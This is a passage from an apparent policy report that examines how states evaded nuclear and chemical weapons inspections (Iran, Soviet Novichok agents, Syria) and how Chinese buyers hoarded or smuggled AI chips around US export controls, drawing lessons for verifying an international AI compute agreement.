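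The methods that worked in South Africa would partly work for AI. Suppose a state declares that a data centre held 5,000 H100-equivalents throughout the past year. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would use about 61,000 megawatt-hours if they ran at full power all year. Electricity bills showing much higher use would suggest that the site had held more chips, which the state might have moved before the entry date. Bills showing exactly 61,000 megawatt-hours would be less conclusive, because about 7,100 chips running at an average of 70 per cent of full power would use the same amount. To tell which explanation was right, inspectors would need operating logs and staff willing to explain them, as they did at the South African plant.

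North Korea's case would be harder to repeat with chips, because they have no marker as reliable as americium. Transistors slow down slightly with use, so a heavily used chip may differ measurably from a new one. But heat, voltage and manufacturing differences also affect ageing, and the result would describe only the chip tested. In North Korea, the declared plutonium exposed other campaigns because inspectors had samples and waste from several of them. A chip in a declared rack shows no physical sign that the other half of its batch is in a secret building, so inspectors would have to find that link in factory and sales records.

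A trained AI model may be the nearest equivalent to a plutonium sample. If a state declares a certain amount of computing and shows inspectors a model that should have needed five times as much, it has either used undeclared chips or found a better training method. The state would claim the better method, and inspectors would struggle to disprove it. Plutonium-241 decays at a known, fixed rate, but the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling at a rate outsiders can only estimate. AI inspectors would therefore depend mainly on records and interviews, which worked in South Africa because the government cooperated.

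## Iran: keeping a weapons team together under inspection

Iran has had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 1974, so its nuclear weapons project was covert from the start. It halted the project in late 2003, but Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who ran it, went on directing defence research with many of the same people until his death in 2020. Iran gave its scientists a new institution and work it could describe in public. Iraq also tried to keep its nuclear scientists, but their skills decayed under sanctions.

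### The AMAD project

The weapons work began in the late 1980s at the Physics Research Centre. By the early 2000s, under Fakhrizadeh, it had become the AMAD Plan, according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015). Engineers worked on detonators, on explosives to compress a uranium core, and on fitting a warhead to the Shahab-3 missile.

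Much of the detail comes from Iran's own files. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) recounts how Israeli agents broke into a warehouse near Tehran in early 2018 and took some 55,000 pages and 55,000 computer files, about a fifth of the archive by Israel's estimate. The documents include an approved and budgeted plan to make five weapons and carry out an underground test. According to Arnold and colleagues, at least one document indicates that a committee including Mohammad Khatami, then president, approved the decision to make weapons.

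In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites. IAEA inspectors began visiting them the following February, a month before the United States invaded Iraq. In October 2003 Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information. Iran began applying the protocol that December, about 16 months after the sites were revealed, so it had that long to prepare for the wider inspections.

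In a National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003 because of international scrutiny and pressure. They also thought Iran was at least keeping open the option of building a bomb.

### Dividing the work

In April 2018, Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, presented the archive and showed documents about a plan to split the work into open and secret parts. Fakhrizadeh was to announce the end of AMAD but continue "special activities" under the heading of scientific development. Research with a plausible civilian or conventional military purpose could continue in public, so only the rest had to be hidden.

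The IAEA's information indicated that Iranian staff recorded their work in full, then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces so that little would reveal what they had been doing. Saddam Hussein told his scientists to keep plans in their heads, but Iran kept them on paper as well. Written records remain when scientists forget details or retire, but Iran lost a large part of its records in one night.

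Iran levelled the Lavisan-Shian site in Tehran, a former headquarters of its weapons programme, in late 2003 and early 2004. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published satellite images of the demolition, and inspectors entered the site that June. Iran refused to let them examine the rubble it had removed, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). Iran says the city took over the land to build an expressway.

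The demolition of Lavisan-Shian seems to have worked. The IAEA still believes that people there drilled and processed undeclared uranium metal on at least two occasions. But its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) explains that it stopped pursuing the matter in 2022, partly because the levelling had left so little to examine. Cleanup was less successful at Varamin, a small uranium-processing plant where Iran knocked down most of the buildings in 2004. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles there 16 years later.

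Fakhrizadeh moved from a new section of the defence ministry to Malek Ashtar University of Technology in Tehran, and then to a site next door, according to an IAEA report of November 2011. There he set up the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, known by its Persian initials as SPND. When the US Treasury imposed sanctions on people and companies linked to SPND in March 2019, it said the organisation had employed as many as 1,500 people, including many AMAD researchers. SPND did other work too, and after Fakhrizadeh's death Iran's defence minister credited him with helping to develop a Covid-19 test.

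Some weapons research continued after the halt. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers between 2005 and 2009, although the calculations were incomplete and fragmented. It found no credible sign of weapons-related work after 2009.

### How much the Israeli source matters

Iran denies that AMAD existed, but in 2015 it confirmed a significant proportion of what the IAEA had learned about the organisations involved. Iran's mission to the IAEA later called the evidence against Iran forged, blamed Israel, and said that sabotage had probably contaminated the sites where inspectors found uranium (*Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025).

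Doubts about documents from intelligence agencies predate the archive. The journalist Gareth Porter listed eight signs that Israel had fabricated an earlier set, which American officials said came from a stolen laptop. The IAEA used those papers in its 2015 assessment, so the assessment doesn't independently confirm that they are authentic.

Some of the later evidence is harder to forge. Inspectors took their own samples at Varamin and two other undeclared sites in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at all three. The IAEA also found that uranium was missing from experiments at a Tehran laboratory between 1995 and 2000. In 2015 it attributed a possible shortfall to measurement uncertainty, but by 2024 it had decided that this could not explain the amount. Iran disputes the calculation. Iran's demolition of Varamin in 2004 is also hard to attribute to saboteurs, even if they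 might have planted the particles.

In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three of the sites had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear program" that lasted until the early 2000s (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*, 2025). There is good reason to accept that conclusion even without the archive.

The archive's source matters more for the years after 2003. Israel chose which documents to take and invited the Harvard researchers to see them, and the researchers acknowledged the limits of their visit, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. They thought the archive left open what plan, if any, Iran had for nuclear weapons after the halt. A memo about continuing work in secret records what officials intended that autumn, so it can't establish what their successors did ten years later.

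Albright and colleagues think that the weapons effort never really ended but became smaller and better hidden. Their best example is Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain. They say that AMAD planned it to make weapon-grade uranium and that work on it continued in secret until Western intelligence found it. Iran had to put it under safeguards after it was exposed in 2009. If they are right, the American estimate of 2007 was overconfident, because it counted secret enrichment as part of the programme that Iran had halted. Fordow shows that Iran kept trying to secure a supply of uranium, but a large enrichment plant is weaker evidence of what the former bomb designers were doing.

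### Scientists as a hidden stock

Inspectors can know where a scientist works and read everything the scientist publishes, and still not know whether a weapons team exists. In 2014 the IAEA asked Iran about published papers on neutron calculations. Iran said they came from the research of someone who had written a doctoral thesis on the subject, and later showed inspectors the thesis. The IAEA noticed that some of the papers' text and figures matched secret weapons studies that other governments had described to it. Iran also refused to discuss its computer models of high explosives because they had conventional military uses, which the IAEA acknowledged.

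A weapons team also loses people over time, although more slowly than chips wear out. If a team of 100 loses 5 per cent of its remaining original members each year, only about 32 are left after 22 years, roughly the time between the halt and the attacks of June 2025. A state that puts the whole team into a secret institute has to recruit replacements secretly too, while one that employs the team at a university can train students openly and decide later whom to ask to join the weapons work. A civilian AI laboratory could do the same, and its researchers could take what they learned on declared chips to a secret site.

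Scientists, unlike equipment, can defect. Shahram Amiri, a physicist at Malek Ashtar University, disappeared during a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009 and turned up in the United States. American officials said he had given them information about the nuclear programme. He returned to Iran in 2010, saying the CIA had kidnapped him, and Iran hanged him in 2016. The United States still tries to recruit informers. In November 2026 Iran cited an American reward for nuclear information as one of its objections to inspections, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

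### Scientists as targets

Attackers began killing Iranian scientists in 2010. Iran blames Israel for all the killings in the table. Israel said little about its role in the earlier ones but claimed responsibility for those in June 2025.

| Date | Victim | Position | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | Masoud Ali-Mohammadi | Physicist, University of Tehran | Bomb |
| November 2010 | Majid Shahriari | Nuclear engineer, Shahid Beheshti University | Bomb |
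| July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad | Electrical engineer | Shooting |
| January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Official at the Natanz enrichment plant | Bomb |
| November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Head of SPND | Remote-controlled gun |
| June 2025 | At least 14 scientists, by Israel's count | Physicists, engineers and chemists | Mostly air strikes |

Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived a car bomb in 2010 and then led Iran's atomic energy organisation, was among those killed in June 2025. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, told the Associated Press that losing the whole group had set the programme back by years, but European ministers said strikes could not destroy what Iran had learned over several decades.

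Both claims are plausible, and which is closer to the truth depends on how many people share each skill. Suppose a bomb project needs five skills and an attacker kills 30 per cent of its specialists at random. The chance that the project loses at least one skill entirely is 83 per cent if only one person has each skill, but 13 per cent if three people do. Teaching and good records therefore protect the project. But a team also needs leaders who know how the parts fit together, and they are probably harder to replace than this calculation implies.

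The killings also make it more dangerous to cooperate with inspectors. In March 2007 the UN Security Council listed Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi in a sanctions resolution, which noted that the IAEA had asked to interview Fakhrizadeh and that Iran had refused. Israel surely did not need the list to identify them, but a government that has watched this happen has a reason to conceal who its experts are, even when their work is legal. An AI agreement under which inspectors monitored named researchers would raise the same fear.

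### The uranium after June 2025

When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg and estimated the rest from operating records. Weapon-grade uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235, and getting from 60 to 90 per cent takes little extra work. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, roughly enough for ten.

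As the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA that it had adopted "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and material and would explain them later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors. In September, Iran signed an agreement on how inspections would resume, but cancelled it on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board demanded information about Iran's uranium.

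Much of Iran's enriched uranium is probably still in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In early 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance. Soil later covered the tunnel entrances, as a photograph in Al Jazeera's *IAEA urges Iran to allow inspections, points at Isfahan* shows. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. In June a draft initial deal to end the war required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, signalled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said they could come only after a final deal.

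By November inspectors still had not been allowed into the damaged sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that they had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter and that the highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. The IAEA also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the 2025 war (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). In December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that no inspectors were in the country and that Iran's own experts would rebuild the damaged sites (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

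### Hiding from inspectors or from bombs

Iran had declared this uranium, and inspectors had counted nearly all of it. If they return, they will know how much to ask for, which they never did with North Korea's plutonium. A state trying to hide a stock from inspectors would not have declared it. Iran announced "special measures" during the bombing and later refused to say where the uranium is, and both actions fit a wish to protect it from attack. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its essential security. The second war began that month, so the fear was reasonable.

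Fear of bombing explains less of Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to sites whose locations are already known. The June 2025 strikes left 13 declared facilities undamaged, including a research reactor in Tehran. Of these, Iran let inspectors into only the three units at Bushehr between late February and early June 2026. It may think inspectors would bring back details useful to an attacker, or it may be withholding access to use in negotiations. Iran could have either motive without running a secret bomb project, but the IAEA can't rule one out without access.

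The strikes have also given Iran a possible excuse for any shortfall. It could eventually show inspectors 380 kg and say that the bombing destroyed or buried the other 60 kg. That 60 kg would contain 36 kg of uranium-235, more than enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to look for traces of it in collapsed tunnels. Iraq had a similar problem proving what it had itself destroyed. If a rival bombed a state's data centres, that state could likewise overstate how many chips it had lost.

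Iran's motive may also change without outsiders noticing. Uranium that Iran moved to protect it from bombs is already out of inspectors' sight, so Iran could later decide to build a weapon without moving it again. The IAEA would need access to the uranium to detect that decision early, but Iran fears that giving access would invite another attack.

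## Chemical weapons: Soviet nerve agents and Syria's declaration

Nuclear inspectors know which materials to look for, because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. But chemists can invent new poisons, so a chemical weapons treaty has to define what it covers, and a state can exploit that definition. The Soviet Union developed a family of nerve agents that negotiators then left off the treaty's lists. In 2013, under threat of American air strikes, Syria declared a large stock of chemical weapons and simply left some out.

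The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that a state keeps for use as a weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it. Its three lists of chemicals, called schedules, largely determine which civilian factories and laboratories must report their work and accept routine inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). An unlisted nerve agent is therefore illegal as a weapon, but routine inspections are not designed to find it.

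### The Foliant programme

In May 1971 the Soviet leadership approved Foliant, a secret programme to develop nerve agents that were more toxic, more stable and easier to produce than existing ones, according to *A History of the Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons Program* (Leitenberg, 2019). The agents became known as Novichok, or "newcomer". The work was legal because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their development or production. A second secret decree, in March 1983, ordered binary versions, in which two less dangerous ingredients mix only after firing.

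In April 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced an end to all production of chemical weapons. But work continued on the new agents, for which a pilot plant had opened in Uzbekistan the year before. In April 1991 Gorbachev secretly awarded the Lenin Prize to the programme's leaders. *Jailed Russian Chemist Is Free-Speech Hero* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) describes a Moscow News article which reported that field tests ended in early 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up. That October scientists at the main laboratory told Will Englund of the Baltimore Sun that they had never stopped looking for better nerve gases. His article, reproduced in *Novichuk* (Lowry, 2018), appeared within days of Russia and other countries presenting the finished treaty to the United Nations.

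Meanwhile, in September 1989, Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and US Secretary of State James Baker had met in Wyoming and agreed to something like an initial declaration. Their governments would exchange data on their chemical weapons and facilities, then inspect each other's sites to check it. In June 1990 the two countries also agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. Neither agreement took full effect. Leitenberg says that massive Russian deception about chemical weapons began with these agreements, and that by January 1994 the United States seriously doubted Russia's figures.

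American officials had no reliable estimate of their own to check those figures against. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, they put the Soviet stock at about 400,000 tons, while the British put it at about 300,000. Russia eventually declared just under 40,000 tonnes, so the gap between the two Western estimates was about two and a half times the whole declaration. Either both estimates were far too high or the Soviet Union had got rid of a great deal. Leitenberg cites reports that in 1987 Gorbachev ordered the military to bury some of the stock and dump some in the sea, so that the total would be comparable to the American one. The chemist Lev Fedorov claimed that the real stock was about ten times the declared one and lay buried at several hundred places.

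Nobody has confirmed these claims, and Western governments may have overestimated a stock they could not see. But the convention would not have made such disposal easy to detect, because a state could destroy weapons without witnesses or records before it took effect. The convention also exempts weapons that a state buried or dumped at sea long ago, although the exemption ends too early to cover anything done in 1987.

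### Would the Soviet Union have developed the agents anyway?

Evading a treaty was probably not the motive in 1971. The superpowers did not promise a joint initiative on chemical disarmament until 1974, and their talks between 1976 and 1980 failed because the Soviet Union refused any verification. In the two-state model, a state gains nothing by preparing to evade inspections that will probably never happen. The 1971 decree also required qualities that any army would want in a chemical weapon. Nobody in the early 1970s could have designed an agent to avoid the treaty's lists, because negotiators did not agree on them until the end of 1991.

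The 1983 decree is better evidence of a wish to evade a treaty. Leitenberg says it was meant to help the Soviet Union catch up with the United States, which had three binary weapons in development. But he adds that the Soviet Union also wanted ingredients that looked like ordinary industrial chemicals, so that it could get round the checks in a future treaty. He gives this as one reason the work was extremely secret, whereas the US Congress had debated binary weapons openly for years. Secrecy alone would prove little, because the Soviet Union kept most of its weapons research secret. The wish to disguise the ingredients is harder to explain without a treaty in mind, although historians know about these decisions largely through former insiders.

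Moscow already had the nerve agents when the Chemical Weapons Convention was nearly finished, and had to decide whether to admit to them. It kept developing them after promising to stop production, rewarded the people responsible, and left the agents out of its declaration. Military competition probably started the Foliant program and would have produced the agents without any treaty. The prospect of inspections then gave the generals a reason to disguise the later weapons and keep quiet about all of them.

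### Vil Mirzayanov's disclosures

Vil Mirzayanov had worked for more than 25 years at the Moscow institute that developed the agents. Part of his job was to make sure foreign spies could not detect traces of the work outside the institute. In the autumn of 1991 he described the programme in a Moscow newspaper. Western governments did not react, his wife told the Los Angeles Times, but he lost his job over it the following February.

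He tried again in September 1992, when he and Fedorov published a fuller account in Moscow News. On 22 October about 15 police and security officers took him from his flat to Lefortovo prison, where he was charged with revealing state secrets. Fedorov was also held briefly. An official in the Russian foreign ministry's disarmament department would not confirm the story, but said that such research would not break any formal pledge, because nobody had yet signed the convention. The official was right about the convention, which opened for signature in January 1993.

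Fedorov believed that the generals had acted without the knowledge of Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president. If so, even an honest president would have signed an incomplete declaration, as Saddam Hussein would have done in 2002. But the generals had not kept the secret from Gorbachev, who had awarded the Lenin Prize to General Anatoly Kuntsevich, among others. Mirzayanov had named Kuntsevich as the man responsible for the new weapon. Yeltsin put Kuntsevich in charge of the committee on the chemical and biological weapons treaties, so he helped decide what Russia disclosed even though he had a personal interest in hiding the programme.

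Other insiders supported Mirzayanov's account. In early 1993, Vladimir Uglev, who had designed some of the agents, described fifteen years of work on them. He relied on his immunity as an elected local councillor, according to Waller's *Post-Soviet Sakharovs* (2016). The US ambassador in Moscow, Thomas Pickering, publicly defended Mirzayanov in January 1994, though Waller complains in an opinion article, *The chemical weapons coverup*, that officials in Washington kept silent. Russia had jailed Mirzayanov a second time by then, but later dropped the case against him, according to FAS's *Chemical Weapons*.

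None of this changed the treaty. Negotiators had agreed on the lists by the end of 1991, shortly after Mirzayanov's first article, and on the full text by September 1992, the month of his second. Leitenberg says that nobody wanted to reopen the negotiations and that the negotiators never discussed it. Reopening one list would have invited every government to reopen something else, and adding the agents would have meant publishing what they were.

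In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. In November 2019 the convention's members agreed to add the Novichok agents to the lists, their first addition. The change took effect in June 2020, nearly 29 years after Mirzayanov's first warning.

Russia might have hidden the agents even if the lists had named them. Members must declare all their chemical weapons, listed or not, and the sites they built mainly to develop them. According to Leitenberg, Russia had still not admitted to the OPCW by 2019 that it had these agents or a programme to develop them, although it told the United States in 1994 that it had done such work and considered it legitimate. The incomplete lists made inspectors less likely to come across the agents and gave officials a basis for argument, but to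 hide the programme Russia still had to omit it from its declaration.

### Syria declares under threat

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria. President Bashar al-Assad's government agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical weapons to avoid the bombing, under pressure from both the United States and Russia, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. Syria joined on 14 September, and the convention took effect there on 14 October. The American and Russian governments also demanded a full list of Syria's chemical weapons within a week of their deal, so Syria had far less time to prepare than the convention's first signatories.

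Syria may already have used some of that time. That September, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing American and Middle Eastern officials, that a Syrian military unit had been moving weapons to as many as 50 sites to make them harder for the United States to track. The moves could have been meant to protect the weapons from air strikes or to prepare to deceive inspectors, and the same is true of Iran's "special measures" for its uranium in 2025. Even if Syria moved weapons only to protect them, it could easily have left them off its declaration later. But there is no public evidence that the weapons that inspectors found in 2026 were among those Syria moved in 2013.

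Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, more than the roughly 1,000 tonnes American and French officials had estimated, so inspectors could not use the total to show that anything was missing. If Syria had hidden another 1% of that amount, the missing 13 tonnes would have been a small accounting error but enough to kill a great many people.

Ships took the last of Syria's declared chemicals out of the country in June 2014, during a civil war, and other countries have since destroyed them all. Uzumcu (2024), who led the OPCW at the time, recalls that more than thirty countries and the European Union paid for the removal mission or contributed equipment and services. Syria also declared 27 production facilities, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of every one, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

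Inspectors had much less success checking whether Syria's declaration was complete. From 2014 a special team questioned Syria about gaps in the declaration, and Assad's government amended it more than a dozen times. As in Iraq, each correction made the rest harder to believe. The OPCW raised 26 issues and had resolved only seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared, or whose fate the inspectors could not verify.

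OPCW investigators concluded that government forces had used chemical weapons after Syria joined the convention, and that the Islamic State group had also used them. In spring 2017, aircraft dropped sarin bombs on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun. The attack on Douma in April 2018 used chlorine. The United States responded to the attacks on Khan Shaykhun and Douma with air strikes (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

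In July 2020 the OPCW's governing council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites behind the Ltamenah attacks. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the convention's members suspended some of its rights, including its vote. By then the government had got most of what it wanted from joining, because it had avoided the large attack it feared in 2013. Losing its vote was a light penalty for a government fighting to survive. The inspectors had good evidence of cheating within a few years but lacked the power to make the government stop.

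### What inspectors have found since December 2024

Assad's government fell in December 2024. Israel immediately bombed what its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, called "residual chemical weapons capabilities", to keep them from extremists. The new authorities promised to cooperate with the OPCW, whose teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme.

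| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2025 to January 2026 | Inspectors sampled decaying buried barrels, and tests later found two chemical warfare agents |
| January 2026 | Inspectors visited sites near Aleppo, and the army began investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from one of them |
| May 2026 | Inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents |
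| June 2026 | Syria declared another production facility, another chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites |
| August 2026 | Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs |
| November 2026 | Inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons |

The most important discovery was the bombs and rockets found in May. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026) reports that the bombs were of the same type as those dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and that the rockets matched those fired at Ghouta. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, 2026) puts the total at more than 70 and says the OPCW confirmed that Assad's declaration was a deliberate fraud.

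The OPCW's wording in May was more cautious. It said that the declaration could not be considered accurate and complete, which allows for poor records and sites lost in the war. These may well explain some omissions, but an army is much less likely to have forgotten weapons of a type it was still using in 2017, so Abdulghany is probably right about the intent. The finds do not yet show how much agent Syria kept. The American representative told the Security Council that the bombs and rockets awaiting destruction in August were empty (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). Syria could also have made some of its undeclared weapons after 2013, in which case they were not part of the stock it failed to declare.

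The convention's members restored Syria's rights in July 2026. In November the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, said she had agreed with Syrian ministers to speed up the work (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Inspectors had visited just over 20 locations in the 14 months to May 2026, and at that rate another 80 would take more than four years. The OPCW (2025) warned that some sites are unguarded and that others may be dangerous because a third country has bombed them. Inspectors also had to leave Syria in March 2026 because the United States and Israel were at war with Iran.

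Even full cooperation may not produce a complete list. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff that he did not expect the declaration ever to be 100 per cent accurate. He blamed this partly on the Israeli air strikes, which may have destroyed weapons along with the evidence that they had existed. The new government therefore faces a milder form of Iraq's difficulty in proving that weapons had been destroyed.

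### Gaps in the definitions and gaps in the inventory

Governments can close a known gap in a treaty's definitions by agreeing on a new rule, without finding any hidden weapons. For the Novichok agents, they did not agree until 2019. Weapons that a state leaves out of its declaration are already illegal, so they require no new rule, but inspectors have to find them. Syria's undeclared weapons stayed hidden until the Assad government fell.

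A definition can also fail because a substance is too ordinary to ban. Chlorine purifies drinking water, so it is on none of the convention's lists, and a cylinder of it becomes a weapon only when someone intends to use it as one. Inspectors who counted only listed chemicals would not have found the chlorine used at Douma. AI chips also have ordinary uses. An agreement that listed chips by model would miss any released after negotiators settled the text, and definitions of restricted AI research would probably go out of date even faster. Listing chips by performance would help cover new models, but would not show what anyone was using them for.

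Insiders exposed both programmes, but at very different stages. Mirzayanov spoke during the notice period, more than five years before the convention took effect, when no inspector had a right to enter his institute. An employee could explain in a newspaper article that the negotiators' lists were missing a new family of agents, something satellite images could not have revealed. But governments that could have acted on his warning found it more convenient not to. Proposals for AI whistleblower schemes deal mostly with protecting people like him, but his case suggests that such schemes also need someone with a duty to respond.

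The OPCW had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014, but it lacked the names of places and people. After Assad fell, inspectors held several rounds of interviews with former weapons experts. By October 2026 they had also received about 100,000 documents (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026). The authorities have detained 18 suspects, including former senior officials in the programme (Statement, *OPCW Finds Undeclared Chemical Weapons in Syria*, 2026). The detainees' accounts need the same caution as those of Saddam's imprisoned officials, but inspectors can check them by digging at the sites the detainees identify.

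## AI chips hoarded and smuggled around US export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to limit China's access to AI chips by banning sales of the most advanced ones. It has tightened and loosened the ban several times, and Chinese buyers often had some warning. Inspectors have never counted a country's AI chips, and the behaviour of these buyers is the only large body of evidence on how people respond when a government restricts the chips.

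### Buying before a ban

The best-known case of hoarding involved high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that an AI chip needs beside its processor. In August 2024 someone leaked to Bloomberg an American plan to stop sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, imposed the ban that December in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). By then Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had stockpiled enough memory for at least a year of planned production, mostly from Samsung of South Korea. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early 2025 report from the think tank CSIS, attributes that figure to unnamed industry sources. IFP, another American think tank, puts the leak nearly six months before the ban, but August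 to December is about four.

If Huawei did all this buying after the leak, it bought memory at least three times as fast as it needed it. Huawei may have started earlier, because Washington had been restricting its suppliers since 2019 and the company had good reason to expect more restrictions. The leak probably made the stockpile bigger, but nobody outside Huawei can say by how much. In the notice-period calculation, a state stops diverting chips because it risks discovery. Huawei did not face that risk because sales of the memory were still legal, so it could keep buying until the last day they were allowed, as long as it had the money and Samsung had the stock.

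Huawei used shell companies to acquire more than 2 million processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip, from TSMC, which broke existing American rules. Each of its Ascend 910C chips uses two dies, and about a quarter of the chips fail during assembly. The dies were therefore enough for about 750,000 working chips, provided Huawei could get the other parts. The Ascend 910C runs finished models at 60 per cent of an H100's speed, so 750,000 of them would do the work of about 450,000 H100s. They are much less suitable for training models.

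SMIC, the company that makes Huawei's chips in China, bought Dutch lithography machines before the Netherlands restricted them in 2023. By late 2024 it had enough of them to process 85,000 advanced wafers a month, but it was making only about 20,000 a month of the most advanced type it produced, because it lacked American tools for other steps.

### Renting before a ban

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. This was legal because BIS had decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

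In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high as the latest American systems. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS then began listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips. The Commerce Department had shelved earlier draft rules, so a ban on these rentals was far from certain. It became more likely in November, after a spying scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

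The Business Times (2026), in *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal*, cites three unnamed people who said that by 12 November Chinese firms were trying to reserve computing capacity abroad because they feared tighter restrictions. A major cloud provider had discussed it internally, some companies had contacted data centre operators, and smaller AI labs were considering it. These accounts don't establish that anyone signed a contract. Demand for computing was rising anyway, but the companies' stated worry was the coming restriction, and they acted before the government had published a rule.

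BIS (2026) announced a US export rule on 15 November, and it took effect on the 19th. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points on an official performance scale, counted across linked sites. That is roughly 760 H100s, which score about 15,800 each. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

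Anyone who reserved a large block of chips in early November may have gained little. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face export restrictions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Rented chips stay in someone else's building, so a government with power over the owner can cut off the customer. The United States could not take back Huawei's memory in the same way, because it was already in Huawei's own warehouses when the ban arrived.

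### Estimating how many chips were smuggled

Smuggling seems to depend heavily on what buyers can get legally. For about a year after October 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, modified chips with slower chip-to-chip connections. They were close enough to the originals that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling, according to reporting that CSIS cites. The United States banned these chips too in October 2023, and by early 2024 large smuggling operations were under way.

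*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates of the same total.

One starts with chips leaving legal trade, which is what Epoch AI means by "diversion". Its list of cases from court papers and press investigations covers about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But most smuggling probably escapes notice, so the researchers divided by the share they thought investigators had found:

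total smuggled = known chips that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

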